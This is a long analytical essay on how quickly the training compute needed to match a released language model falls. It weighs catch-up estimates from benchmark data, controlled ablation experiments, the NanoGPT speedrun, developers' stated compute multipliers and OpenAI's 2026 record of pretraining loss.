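Even a perfect measurement of catch-up would not give the right g for every rival, because the line follows the world's most efficient developer at each date. A rival with weaker methods will catch up later than the line implies.

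### Outliers and guessed compute

Each of Scher's lines is based on two to eight record-holders, so a single model can have a large influence. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used far more compute than that level required, not because methods improved tenfold in a week. Ho and colleagues warn of a similar problem with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply a 244-million-fold saving (5^12) in a year.

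A commenter on Scher's analysis objected that its results came mainly from Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had used a lot of compute to compensate for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the calculation without either model, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. At the score of 45, removing Grok 3 still left a factor of more than 3,000 a year. The commenter withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but considered the fall from 57 to 44 large for so few data points and preferred the median. The median does seem preferable, because the weighted average depends so heavily on a single score level.

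The objection also affects the value of a release, regardless of its effect on the average. The formula for months gained assumes that, on release day, training an equally capable model would take as much compute as the released one did. If the publisher trained inefficiently, an efficient rival would need less compute even then. A model like Grok 3 would then embody much more compute than it saves its recipients.

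Many of the compute figures are guesses, because developers of closed models seldom publish the size of their training runs. Catalogues either estimate it or leave the model out. A line through the models that used the least compute is especially sensitive to errors in these estimates. A model whose compute is underestimated may falsely appear to set a record, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a factor of 200 because of a few wrong entries in the database, which he then corrected. He got a median of 13 using only the estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident, and 70 using all of them.

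Missing models also distort the lines. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it is left out because nobody has a good estimate of its training compute. If it were included, the line would not start with Grok 3 and its slope would be gentler.

### Test scores, post-training and longer answers

A rising score does not always mean a more capable model. Developers tune newer models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both make the compute needed for a given ability look smaller than it is. The Intelligence Index also included tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps, which hardly any developer was training for in 2023. Scher accepted these limitations but argued that someone who wants to know what it will cost to train a model for the work that matters in late 2026 should use tests of that work.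 He granted that this is a different question from how much compute it takes to match everything an older model could do. A rival deciding whether to download a model or train its equal needs a comparison that covers the abilities it wants from the released model, and a high score on newer tasks may not guarantee those abilities. Ho thinks that tuning to tests justifies only a small reduction in fast estimates, because newer models do carry over some of what they learn to other work.

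The estimates leave out different parts of post-training, which affects them in opposite ways. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues left out the benefits, so its estimate is probably too low for models that owe much of their skill to post-training. Scher's scores include the benefits, but his compute figures mostly exclude post-training. He thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models he included. The share was much higher for some, including Grok 4, and his method becomes less reliable as developers use more compute for post-training.

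Reasoning models also complicate these estimates. They write out long intermediate steps before answering, so they can reach a given score with less training compute but use more compute per answer. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort and ignored the running cost. When a commenter criticised this, Scher replied that a single task usually costs little even for people with modest budgets, citing a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. The commenter answered that running costs do matter for the kinds of work that customers now pay for.

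The commenter has a point about rivals short of chips, because the same chips have to train models and run them. A rival that can match a released model only by having its own model reason for ten times as long has not fully replaced the released one. But longer reasoning cannot be the whole explanation for cheaper models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April 2026 that some models with reasoning switched off matched the scores that leading reasoning models had reached less than a year earlier.

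### Developers with unequal methods

The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date, a weakness in the fitted formulas that more data would not fix. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that the estimate of g can be badly wrong if the quality of methods varies between developers and affects how much data or compute they use.

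Suppose a developer with unusually good methods trains the best models in the catalogue on little text, while its competitors train mediocre ones on far more. A formula that ignores the difference in methods will then show almost no benefit from extra text. Because the amount of training text and performance have both grown enormously over the years, the formula will overestimate the improvement due to the passage of time, and progress in methods will look faster than it was. The error goes the other way if the developers with the most data also have the best methods, which is plausible too, since both take skilled engineers.

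Whitfill tested the size of the effect by simulation, using the dates and data sizes from the 2024 study and assuming that data efficiency improved by 45% a year. The fitted rate was only 16.5% a year when developers with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). These numbers depend on how unequal he assumed the developers to be.

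A comparison with experiments suggests that the real error could be larger. The exponent β in the scaling law is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping methods fixed, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. Since the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, Whitfill's first guess is that the study overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. If that applied to the whole estimate, compute requirements would have halved every six years instead of every eight months, and g would be about 1.1. Ho and colleagues attributed the low exponent to the sizes of the models in their data, and Whitfill grants that many things besides unequal methods could explain it. Ho nevertheless called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper in February 2026.

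Mertens and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by estimating a separate efficiency for each major developer. With this adjustment, the progress shared by all developers came to a factor of 7.5 between the study's earliest period, centred on spring 2023, and its last, centred on late 2024, or a factor of about 3.5 a year. In their estimates, though, the whole gain had arrived by mid-2024, which suggests either a pause afterwards or a good deal of noise.

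The differences between developers were larger than the shared progress. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times. Microsoft's methods probably were not 26 times as good as DeepSeek's. Microsoft specialised in small models trained on carefully selected and machine-written text, and exam questions may suit such models particularly well. Even among models by the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Controlling for the developer therefore removes only some of the variation that worried Whitfill.

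A constant g may also be the wrong thing to estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that formulas which add a time term to compute are misspecified, because past improvements have mostly favoured large training runs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that progress varied with the task. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the highest scores developers could expect at each level of pretraining compute. Limits estimated from earlier models still fit later ones well on four of six tests, while in mathematics the limit kept rising. If better methods had cut the compute needed for those four tests by a factor of 10 a year, later models should have exceeded the old limits, unless scores were already close to the maximum. A released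 model's mathematical skill may thus come to need little compute to reproduce, while some of its other abilities still need a lot.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

In December 2025, Scher made a testable forecast based on his view. The reference model was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, which scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index and took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, the least training compute used to reach a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% range of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had criticised his method predicted 3 × 10^23, with a range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Their central forecasts differed by a factor of only 1.6, though the commenter added that this measure would probably overstate the rate of progress.

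The forecasts can no longer be checked as written, because the index has changed and a score of 65 on the newer versions is not equivalent to the 65 in the forecasts. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three of the index's tests, including MMLU-Pro, as VentureBeat reported. The best models then scored 50, down from 73 on the previous version, according to the news site The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index again in June to give more weight to long tasks that use tools, and version 5.0 was in use by November, when Raschka updated his gallery of language models.

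Small models improved in the meantime. Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion weights, scored within one point of a 1.7-trillion-weight DeepSeek model on the version of the index then in use. But a model with few weights can still take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 uses all 27 billion weights on every token, training it on about 24 trillion tokens would take as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did.

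The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* pages both list a score of 144. Alibaba released the Qwen model on February 25, 2026, five months after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out. The Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, so training takes about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token. It would meet Scher's central forecast if Alibaba trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, and the commenter's forecast at about 17 trillion, but Alibaba has not published the number of training tokens.

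Its predecessor, which also used about 3 billion weights per token, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train by Scher's estimate. If the newer model took the same, it matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about a fifth of the compute. That is more compute than either central forecast, but within both ranges and seven months before the deadline. If Alibaba used twice as much text, the reduction is only a factor of 2.4, which is within Scher's wide range but outside the commenter's. A tie between two models on one index is weak evidence, as the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 showed. But if the newer model did take about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, replacement compute at this level fell at least fivefold within the year, faster than the old figure of 3.

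## Controlled experiments that retrain models with old and new methods

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a training method, which is hard to do with catalogues of released models because developers also differ in budget, data and engineering skill. Researchers usually run an ablation, in which they train a model with the method and again without it, keep everything else the same, and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. If the model needs 2 × 10^15 FLOP without the method and 10^15 with it, the method gives a twofold efficiency gain. Large training runs cost too much to repeat in this way, so researchers use small models and then have to judge whether the results hold for large ones.

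### What individual changes save

Ho and colleagues' estimated halving time of eight months amounts to a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that gain by experiment. Their basic model was a transformer with 3.6 million weights, about a hundred thousand times smaller than the largest Llama 3 model. They undid one improvement at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

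Most of the gains were small. The largest came from moving normalisation to an earlier point in each layer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Adam, a popular rule for adjusting the weights, cut compute by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler rule. A newer way of marking each word's position cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula that transforms numbers between multiplications, cut it by a factor of 1.17. Changing how fast the adjustments shrink during training made a difference of under 5%.

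The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four later improvements together, the saving was 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the individual results gives 3.55-fold. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the surrounding parts don't fit it. Similarly, removing one part from a modern model does more harm than replacing the whole set with older parts that worked well together. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers therefore overestimates progress.

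### A gain that grows with the size of the run

By contrast, the efficiency gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer grew with compute. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can use every earlier word directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for transformers and 11 million for LSTMs. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

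A gain like this, which grows with the compute used in training, is called scale-dependent. It arises when one design's loss falls faster than another's as compute increases. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss is a · F^(−α) for an LSTM and b · F^(−β) for a transformer, where F is training compute. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with F:

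gain = (a/b)^(1/α) · F^(β/α − 1).

The gain doesn't depend on F if α and β are equal, and it rises with F if β is larger than α. The two measured gains imply that it rises about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, a modern transformer and one built roughly to the 2017 design improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the gain between them barely depended on compute.

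The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between more weights and more text. In 2020 an OpenAI team led by Kaplan advised putting most additional compute into more weights. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed with a model called Chinchilla that weights and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derived the effect of this correction mathematically instead of training models to measure it. They found that it saves little compute in runs as small as those the OpenAI team had studied, but reduces the compute needed almost tenfold in the largest runs they consider.

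They then extended the transformer's line to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the trend they used gives as the frontier for 2023. The transformer's gain at that size is 725-fold, the Chinchilla correction adds 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 6,930. Spread over 11 years, that is a factor of 2.23 a year. At about 10^23 FLOP, their figure for 2025, the total exceeds 20,000. A revision in November 2026 changed the numbers:

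| Gain over an LSTM | First version, 2025 | Revision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at about 10^15 FLOP | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Measured at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26 | 29 |
| Extrapolated to the compute of 2017 | 91 | 77 |
| Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Average yearly factor, 2012 to 2023 | 2.23 | 2.1 |
| Share of the gain from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The shares in the last row are ratios of logarithms, because gains multiply. In the first version, the two scale-dependent changes together gave a 2,700-fold gain and the total gain was 6,930-fold, so their share is ln 2,700 / ln 6,930, or 89%.

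### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17. Extending the results to 10^23 FLOP means assuming that a straight line on logarithmic axes stays straight over at least five more orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, called this heroic and noted that the relationship between gains and scale might change at larger scales.

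Small errors in the slope greatly change the predicted gain over that distance. In the formula above, the exponent of F is about 0.42. Raising or lowering it by 0.1 would multiply or divide the predicted gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by 3.7. When the paper was revised, both measured gains went up, but the ratio between them fell from 4.1 to 3.7, which made the line less steep, and the extrapolated total halved. The revised paper's sensitivity test gives a range of 485 to 35,860 for the extrapolation, and a wider range of 17 to 2.16 million.

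The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to train transformers at increasing sizes and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap or change its slope. Their transformer results are better supported, since loss fell with compute at close to the rate found in an independent study that used similar data.

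Other estimates of the transformer's gain are of the same order as theirs for 2017. Ho and colleagues had put it at 60-fold, and another team at 20- to 50-fold for runs of around 10^19 FLOP. These estimates support the claim that the gain was already large by then. They are weak evidence on whether it reached the thousands at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because that is over a thousand times the compute the second team considered.

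The evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds a newer example, the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimates differ, but in each study the gain increases with compute.

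### What a smaller rival collects

If the largest gains grow with compute, a compute-constrained rival gets less from a new method than the leaders do. For example, if a new method reduces the compute needed tenfold in a run of 10^26 FLOP, and its gain depends on scale as strongly as the transformer's did, it saves only 3.8-fold in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A rival limited to 10^25 FLOP could then train a model as good as one that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods. To match a released model that took 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, it would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice what it has. If the saving were tenfold at every scale, the rival could match the released model immediately.

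Also, only a developer that keeps enlarging its training runs keeps getting larger gains from a scale-dependent method. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 along the rising compute frontier with a 155-fold gain for a developer that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. For a rival with a tenth of the compute and no new chips, the formula for months gained gives 23 months at the faster rate and 43 at the slower one.

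The 43-month figure does not apply to any rival that governments worry about. A group with sixteen H100s could perform 10^18 operations in under three minutes, and in 100 days it could complete a run four times as large as the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues take as the 2023 frontier. Chinese developers use far more compute. The experiments therefore support the view that progress is slower for smaller developers, but they do not show how much slower it is at the scale of these rivals.

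The measured rate also depends on which older design researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues find that the advantage of a mixture-of-experts transformer over an LSTM grows 63% a year as frontier runs get larger. They treat its advantage over an ordinary transformer as a constant factor of two, which doesn't grow at all. The second comparison is closer to a rival's situation today, because a released model is already a transformer and the rival already knows how to train one. The advantage over LSTMs therefore doesn't reduce the compute the rival needs, which falls only with improvements on the released model's own methods.

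Some gains shrink as runs get larger, which helps smaller developers. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering training text improves small runs but eventually harms large ones, because a big enough model learns something useful even from poor text. Epoch AI points out that models improved considerably in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods.

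### Remaking GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, gives a more concrete measure, because people have repeatedly trained models to match it. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reported beating GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests with a model that took 3.04 hours to train on eight H100s and cost about $73. He used nanochat, his open-source program for training a small chatbot from scratch. In the account that Willison reproduced, OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

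This is a fall in dollars, and only part of it is a fall in FLOP. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough split:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Optimisation for particular chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600. Optimisation here means getting a chip to do the same operations faster, for example by moving data around less, so it lowers cost but not training compute. Only the factors for learning methods and data reduce training compute, and they multiply to 40, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, replacement compute halves every 16 months.

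Byrnes uses similar reasoning to dispute a higher estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He presents the split as a plausibility check. He had never trained a language model, and he chose factors consistent with the known total. Commenters on an earlier version thought he had attributed too much of the gain to optimisation. One listed published training runs in which developers reached 30% of a chip's maximum speed in 2019 and between 38 and 55% in 2024, a less than twofold gain. Byrnes revised the essay in response.

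The hardware factor is better supported. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) divides each chip's speed by its rental price and gets a larger factor, about 10 between 2019 and 2024. But he uses NVIDIA's listed speed for the H100, which is twice what ordinary training can reach. At the lower speed, his prices give a factor of 5.5, close to Byrnes's 6.

### How much comes from better data

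Byrnes attributes more of the improvement to data than to learning methods, as does Beren Millidge (2025) in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. But Millidge saw signs that model design was starting to matter more again, such as DeepSeek's memory-saving version of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look back at earlier words.

For *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models using old recipes on new text and new recipes on old text, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favored models trained on similar text.

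At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 text contained about nine billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 text contained pages that a trained classifier picked from a scrape of the whole web as likely to improve a model most.

Together, the 2025 recipe and text increased efficiency 1.57-fold per year since 2019, or about 15-fold in total. That is much less than the 44-fold gain you get by multiplying their separate gains, and barely more than the gain from text alone. The improvements overlapped, as they did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

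The share due to data depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older Reddit-based text, probably because the questions were in ordinary English prose. The Pile models might have done better on questions about programming. Patel and Han also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models.

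Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain from better data comes from using data better. OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while Karpathy made a single pass over a larger collection. Gundlach puts the total gain from data at around tenfold, but guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, would account for only a two- to fourfold gain.

Patel and Han used only public collections of text, so any developer could have had the 12-fold saving. The leading companies now also pay experts to write training material and use their own strongest models to produce more, and rivals cannot download that material.

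### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition, try to train a model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s, using fixed data. The model may use at most about 124 million weights per token, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up in 22 months.

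This is 6.5-fold a year, far faster than in the other experiments, but the contestants started with a model of 2019 design and first added what researchers had published since. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to ideas that contestants adapted, and 1.6, or about 1.3 a year, to ideas that originated in the competition. A rival with access to published research can thus catch up quickly on several years of progress and then slow down, because it has to find the next improvements itself.

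The NanoGPT speedrun record fell in bursts. It reached three minutes by January 2025 and stayed close to that until July. Over the next three months it fell to two minutes and 20 seconds, largely through improvements that nobody had published elsewhere, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

Gundlach estimated that almost all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations. Running the operations faster contributed only about 1.1-fold, perhaps because the starting program was already well optimised. Since the starting point represents the methods of 2019, he spread the gain over seven years, or about 1.6-fold a year. Including a tenfold gain from data raises this to about 2.2-fold a year.

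The speedrun rate is close to the other small-scale figures. The first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues also gives about 1.6-fold a year at 10^18 FLOP, if its 155-fold gain is spread over 2012 to 2023. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the study accounts for a gain of only 2.9-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that the study missed some improvements and that some speedrun tricks work only in the competition.

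### From small models to large ones

Some discoveries made on small models also work in larger ones. Muon, a rule for adjusting weights, came out of the third speedrun record, and developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Contestants who applied the speedrun methods to a model with 1.5 billion weights got almost as large a gain as with 124 million. But the largest Llama 3 model is 270 times bigger than the 1.5-billion-weight model, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models.

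Small experiments can also miss the main benefit of a method. As clusters and models grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and exchanging data between chips can take up most of the time. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design was valuable because it removed such obstacles and so let developers use more compute. A method that stops a run on 16,000 chips from failing may save no compute on eight, but a developer that needs a run of that size to match a released model could fail without it.

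The most important thing these experiments leave out is post-training, since they measure only loss or performance on simple tests. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The trial-and-error training behind these models reinforces successes, so it works only if a model sometimes succeeds. Forethought notes that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and thinks the gains from this training probably depend on scale too. Nobody has measured how those gains change with compute.

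These gaps make 1.6 a year a poor estimate of g for a rival trying to match a recent model. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the compute and no new chips would wait 59 months, compared with 12 months at Ho's guess of 10 a year. Post-training and methods that help only in large runs probably explain part of the difference, and they would shorten the wait for any rival able to use them. Distillation probably explains another part, but it would not help a rival without access to a stronger model.

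## Developers' own figures on training efficiency

A leading developer's own figures could settle much of the disagreement over g, the yearly factor by which replacement compute falls. The developer knows the compute of every run it has made, including the failed ones, and can see how its methods perform at full size. Outsiders have to estimate how much compute closed models took, and they can afford to test methods only on small models.

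Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how a company could calculate its gain in training efficiency from its scaling curves, which predict how well a set of methods performs at each amount of compute. In his invented example, the company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. According to the 2025 curve, the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient.

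That number is too high for a developer whose runs are not growing, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. Davidson's second calculation corrects for this by using the 2026 methods in a run of only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain is 2.5-fold. He guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first calculation. A rival with limited compute would need the second calculation, done at the size of its own largest run.

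Davidson urges companies to publish the data for these calculations, but companies have commercial reasons not to. OpenAI released a much more limited set of measurements in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the measurements would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with a similar record from his own company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

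### Amodei's compute multipliers

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a yearly rate in a January 2025 essay, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes at length. He calls each improvement in training efficiency a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a developer can spend $5 million to reach a coding test score that used to cost $10 million. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2 and, occasionally, one of about 10.

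His team had estimated in 2020 that methods improved 1.68-fold a year. He thought progress had probably sped up a lot since then and guessed the rate was now about 4-fold a year. For a rival with a tenth of the compute and no new chips, a release would save 53 months at the older rate and 20 months at the newer one.

Amodei did not explain how he arrived at 4. Two medium-sized discoveries a year would be enough to reach it, or seven or eight small ones, if their effects multiply. But in the small experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, such savings overlapped, so a company that multiplied gains it had measured separately could overestimate its progress.

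Byrnes also objects that improving by a factor of 4 a year would make training about 16,000 times as efficient in seven years, whereas he estimates that better learning methods, apart from the transformer, have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He suspects that Amodei's figure includes some gains that outsiders already count as growth in compute or better hardware.

In one of Byrnes's examples, a company gets 60% of its chips' maximum speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back up to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. Amodei might record that as a compute multiplier, but an outsider would see only that the company has more chips and runs them at 60%, as before. Multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 would count the same improvement twice. In Byrnes's other example, a new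 chip can calculate with less precise numbers. Engineers adapt the training program to use them, which cuts the cost by a factor of 1.3, but the chip's higher listed speed already includes that gain.

Part of the objection depends on applying today's rate to the past. Amodei wrote that progress had sped up, and if the rate was 1.68-fold a year until 2020 and then climbed steadily to 4-fold by 2025, the gain over seven years is about 330-fold. Byrnes considers this kind of reading too generous and thinks Amodei must believe in at least a 3,000-fold gain. Patel and Han found gains of 12-fold from public text and 3.7-fold from public methods between 2019 and 2025, which multiply to about 44-fold, far less than even the 330-fold figure. Private training data and methods that help only in large runs could explain some of the difference. So could methods that let models handle long texts without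 running out of memory, which Byrnes thinks are important but cannot quantify.

Amodei also gave his examples in dollars, and he explicitly includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. This is a reasonable way for a company to track its costs, but treating the result as a fall in FLOP is a mistake. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. If the factor of 4 includes that growth, the fall in FLOP is only 2.7-fold a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget and unrestricted access to chips would benefit from both kinds of progress and catch up in 20 months. Counting the hardware gain twice would wrongly shorten that to 15 months. If the rival could not buy the new chips, it would need 28 months.

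### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits to the pace of AI development. The measurements show how well 13 of the company's base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of their training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss, or log-perplexity, is calculated. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages over all tokens. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German summary of the post, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. This means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40% and the recent model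 47%. An unreleased internal OpenAI model does better still.

The loss fell very unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Among the models released between them, only the unusually large GPT-4.5 stood out. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

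In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of drawing the trend give a speed-up of fourfold to tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

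A speed-up is surprising because scaling laws predict a slowdown. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the reducible part of the loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so it falls by less each year.

Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it was and the flat stretch would look flatter. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole curve's shape could be an artifact. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. A developer could also lower the loss on this sample by training on more code, without making its models better at predicting other text.

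### A real acceleration or a delayed one

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. By this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Having fixed its problems, OpenAI could apply the accumulated improvements and also use the chips it had bought in the meantime for larger runs. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the next base model, which leaves enough time for a large run of three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

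The numbers fit this account fairly well. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to less than 0.09 between 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, so OpenAI's base models stalled after GPT-4, at least on this measure. Spreading the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76 over the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4 gives about 0.04 a year, a quarter of METR's recent rate.

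Anthropic's record gives some support to both readings. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. A smaller break is to be expected under gw's explanation, because Anthropic had not stalled. But if Anthropic's loss really did start falling faster, a delay at OpenAI cannot be the only cause. The two companies measure loss on different data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

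Broader measures show no sudden change. METR found no break at that time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in an index of its own, and Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had been steady. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, METR staff suggest that the mismatch arises because models also differ in how well they use the extra tokens they write while reasoning. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way while the loss was flat, and mainly through pretraining since then, which would explain why overall capability rose steadily.

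Progress did speed up on one measure, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. KIberblick cites METR's finding that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with an average of seven months from 2019 to 2025. A six-year average cannot show when the faster pace began, so the finding is weak support for a break in February 2026.

### Why loss without compute gives no efficiency rate

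Even if the loss record is accurate, g cannot be calculated from it, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute went into each model. Raschka would have liked the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, where compute savings would appear as a leftward shift of the curve. On a chart with dates, a large run with old methods and a small run with better ones can produce the same point.

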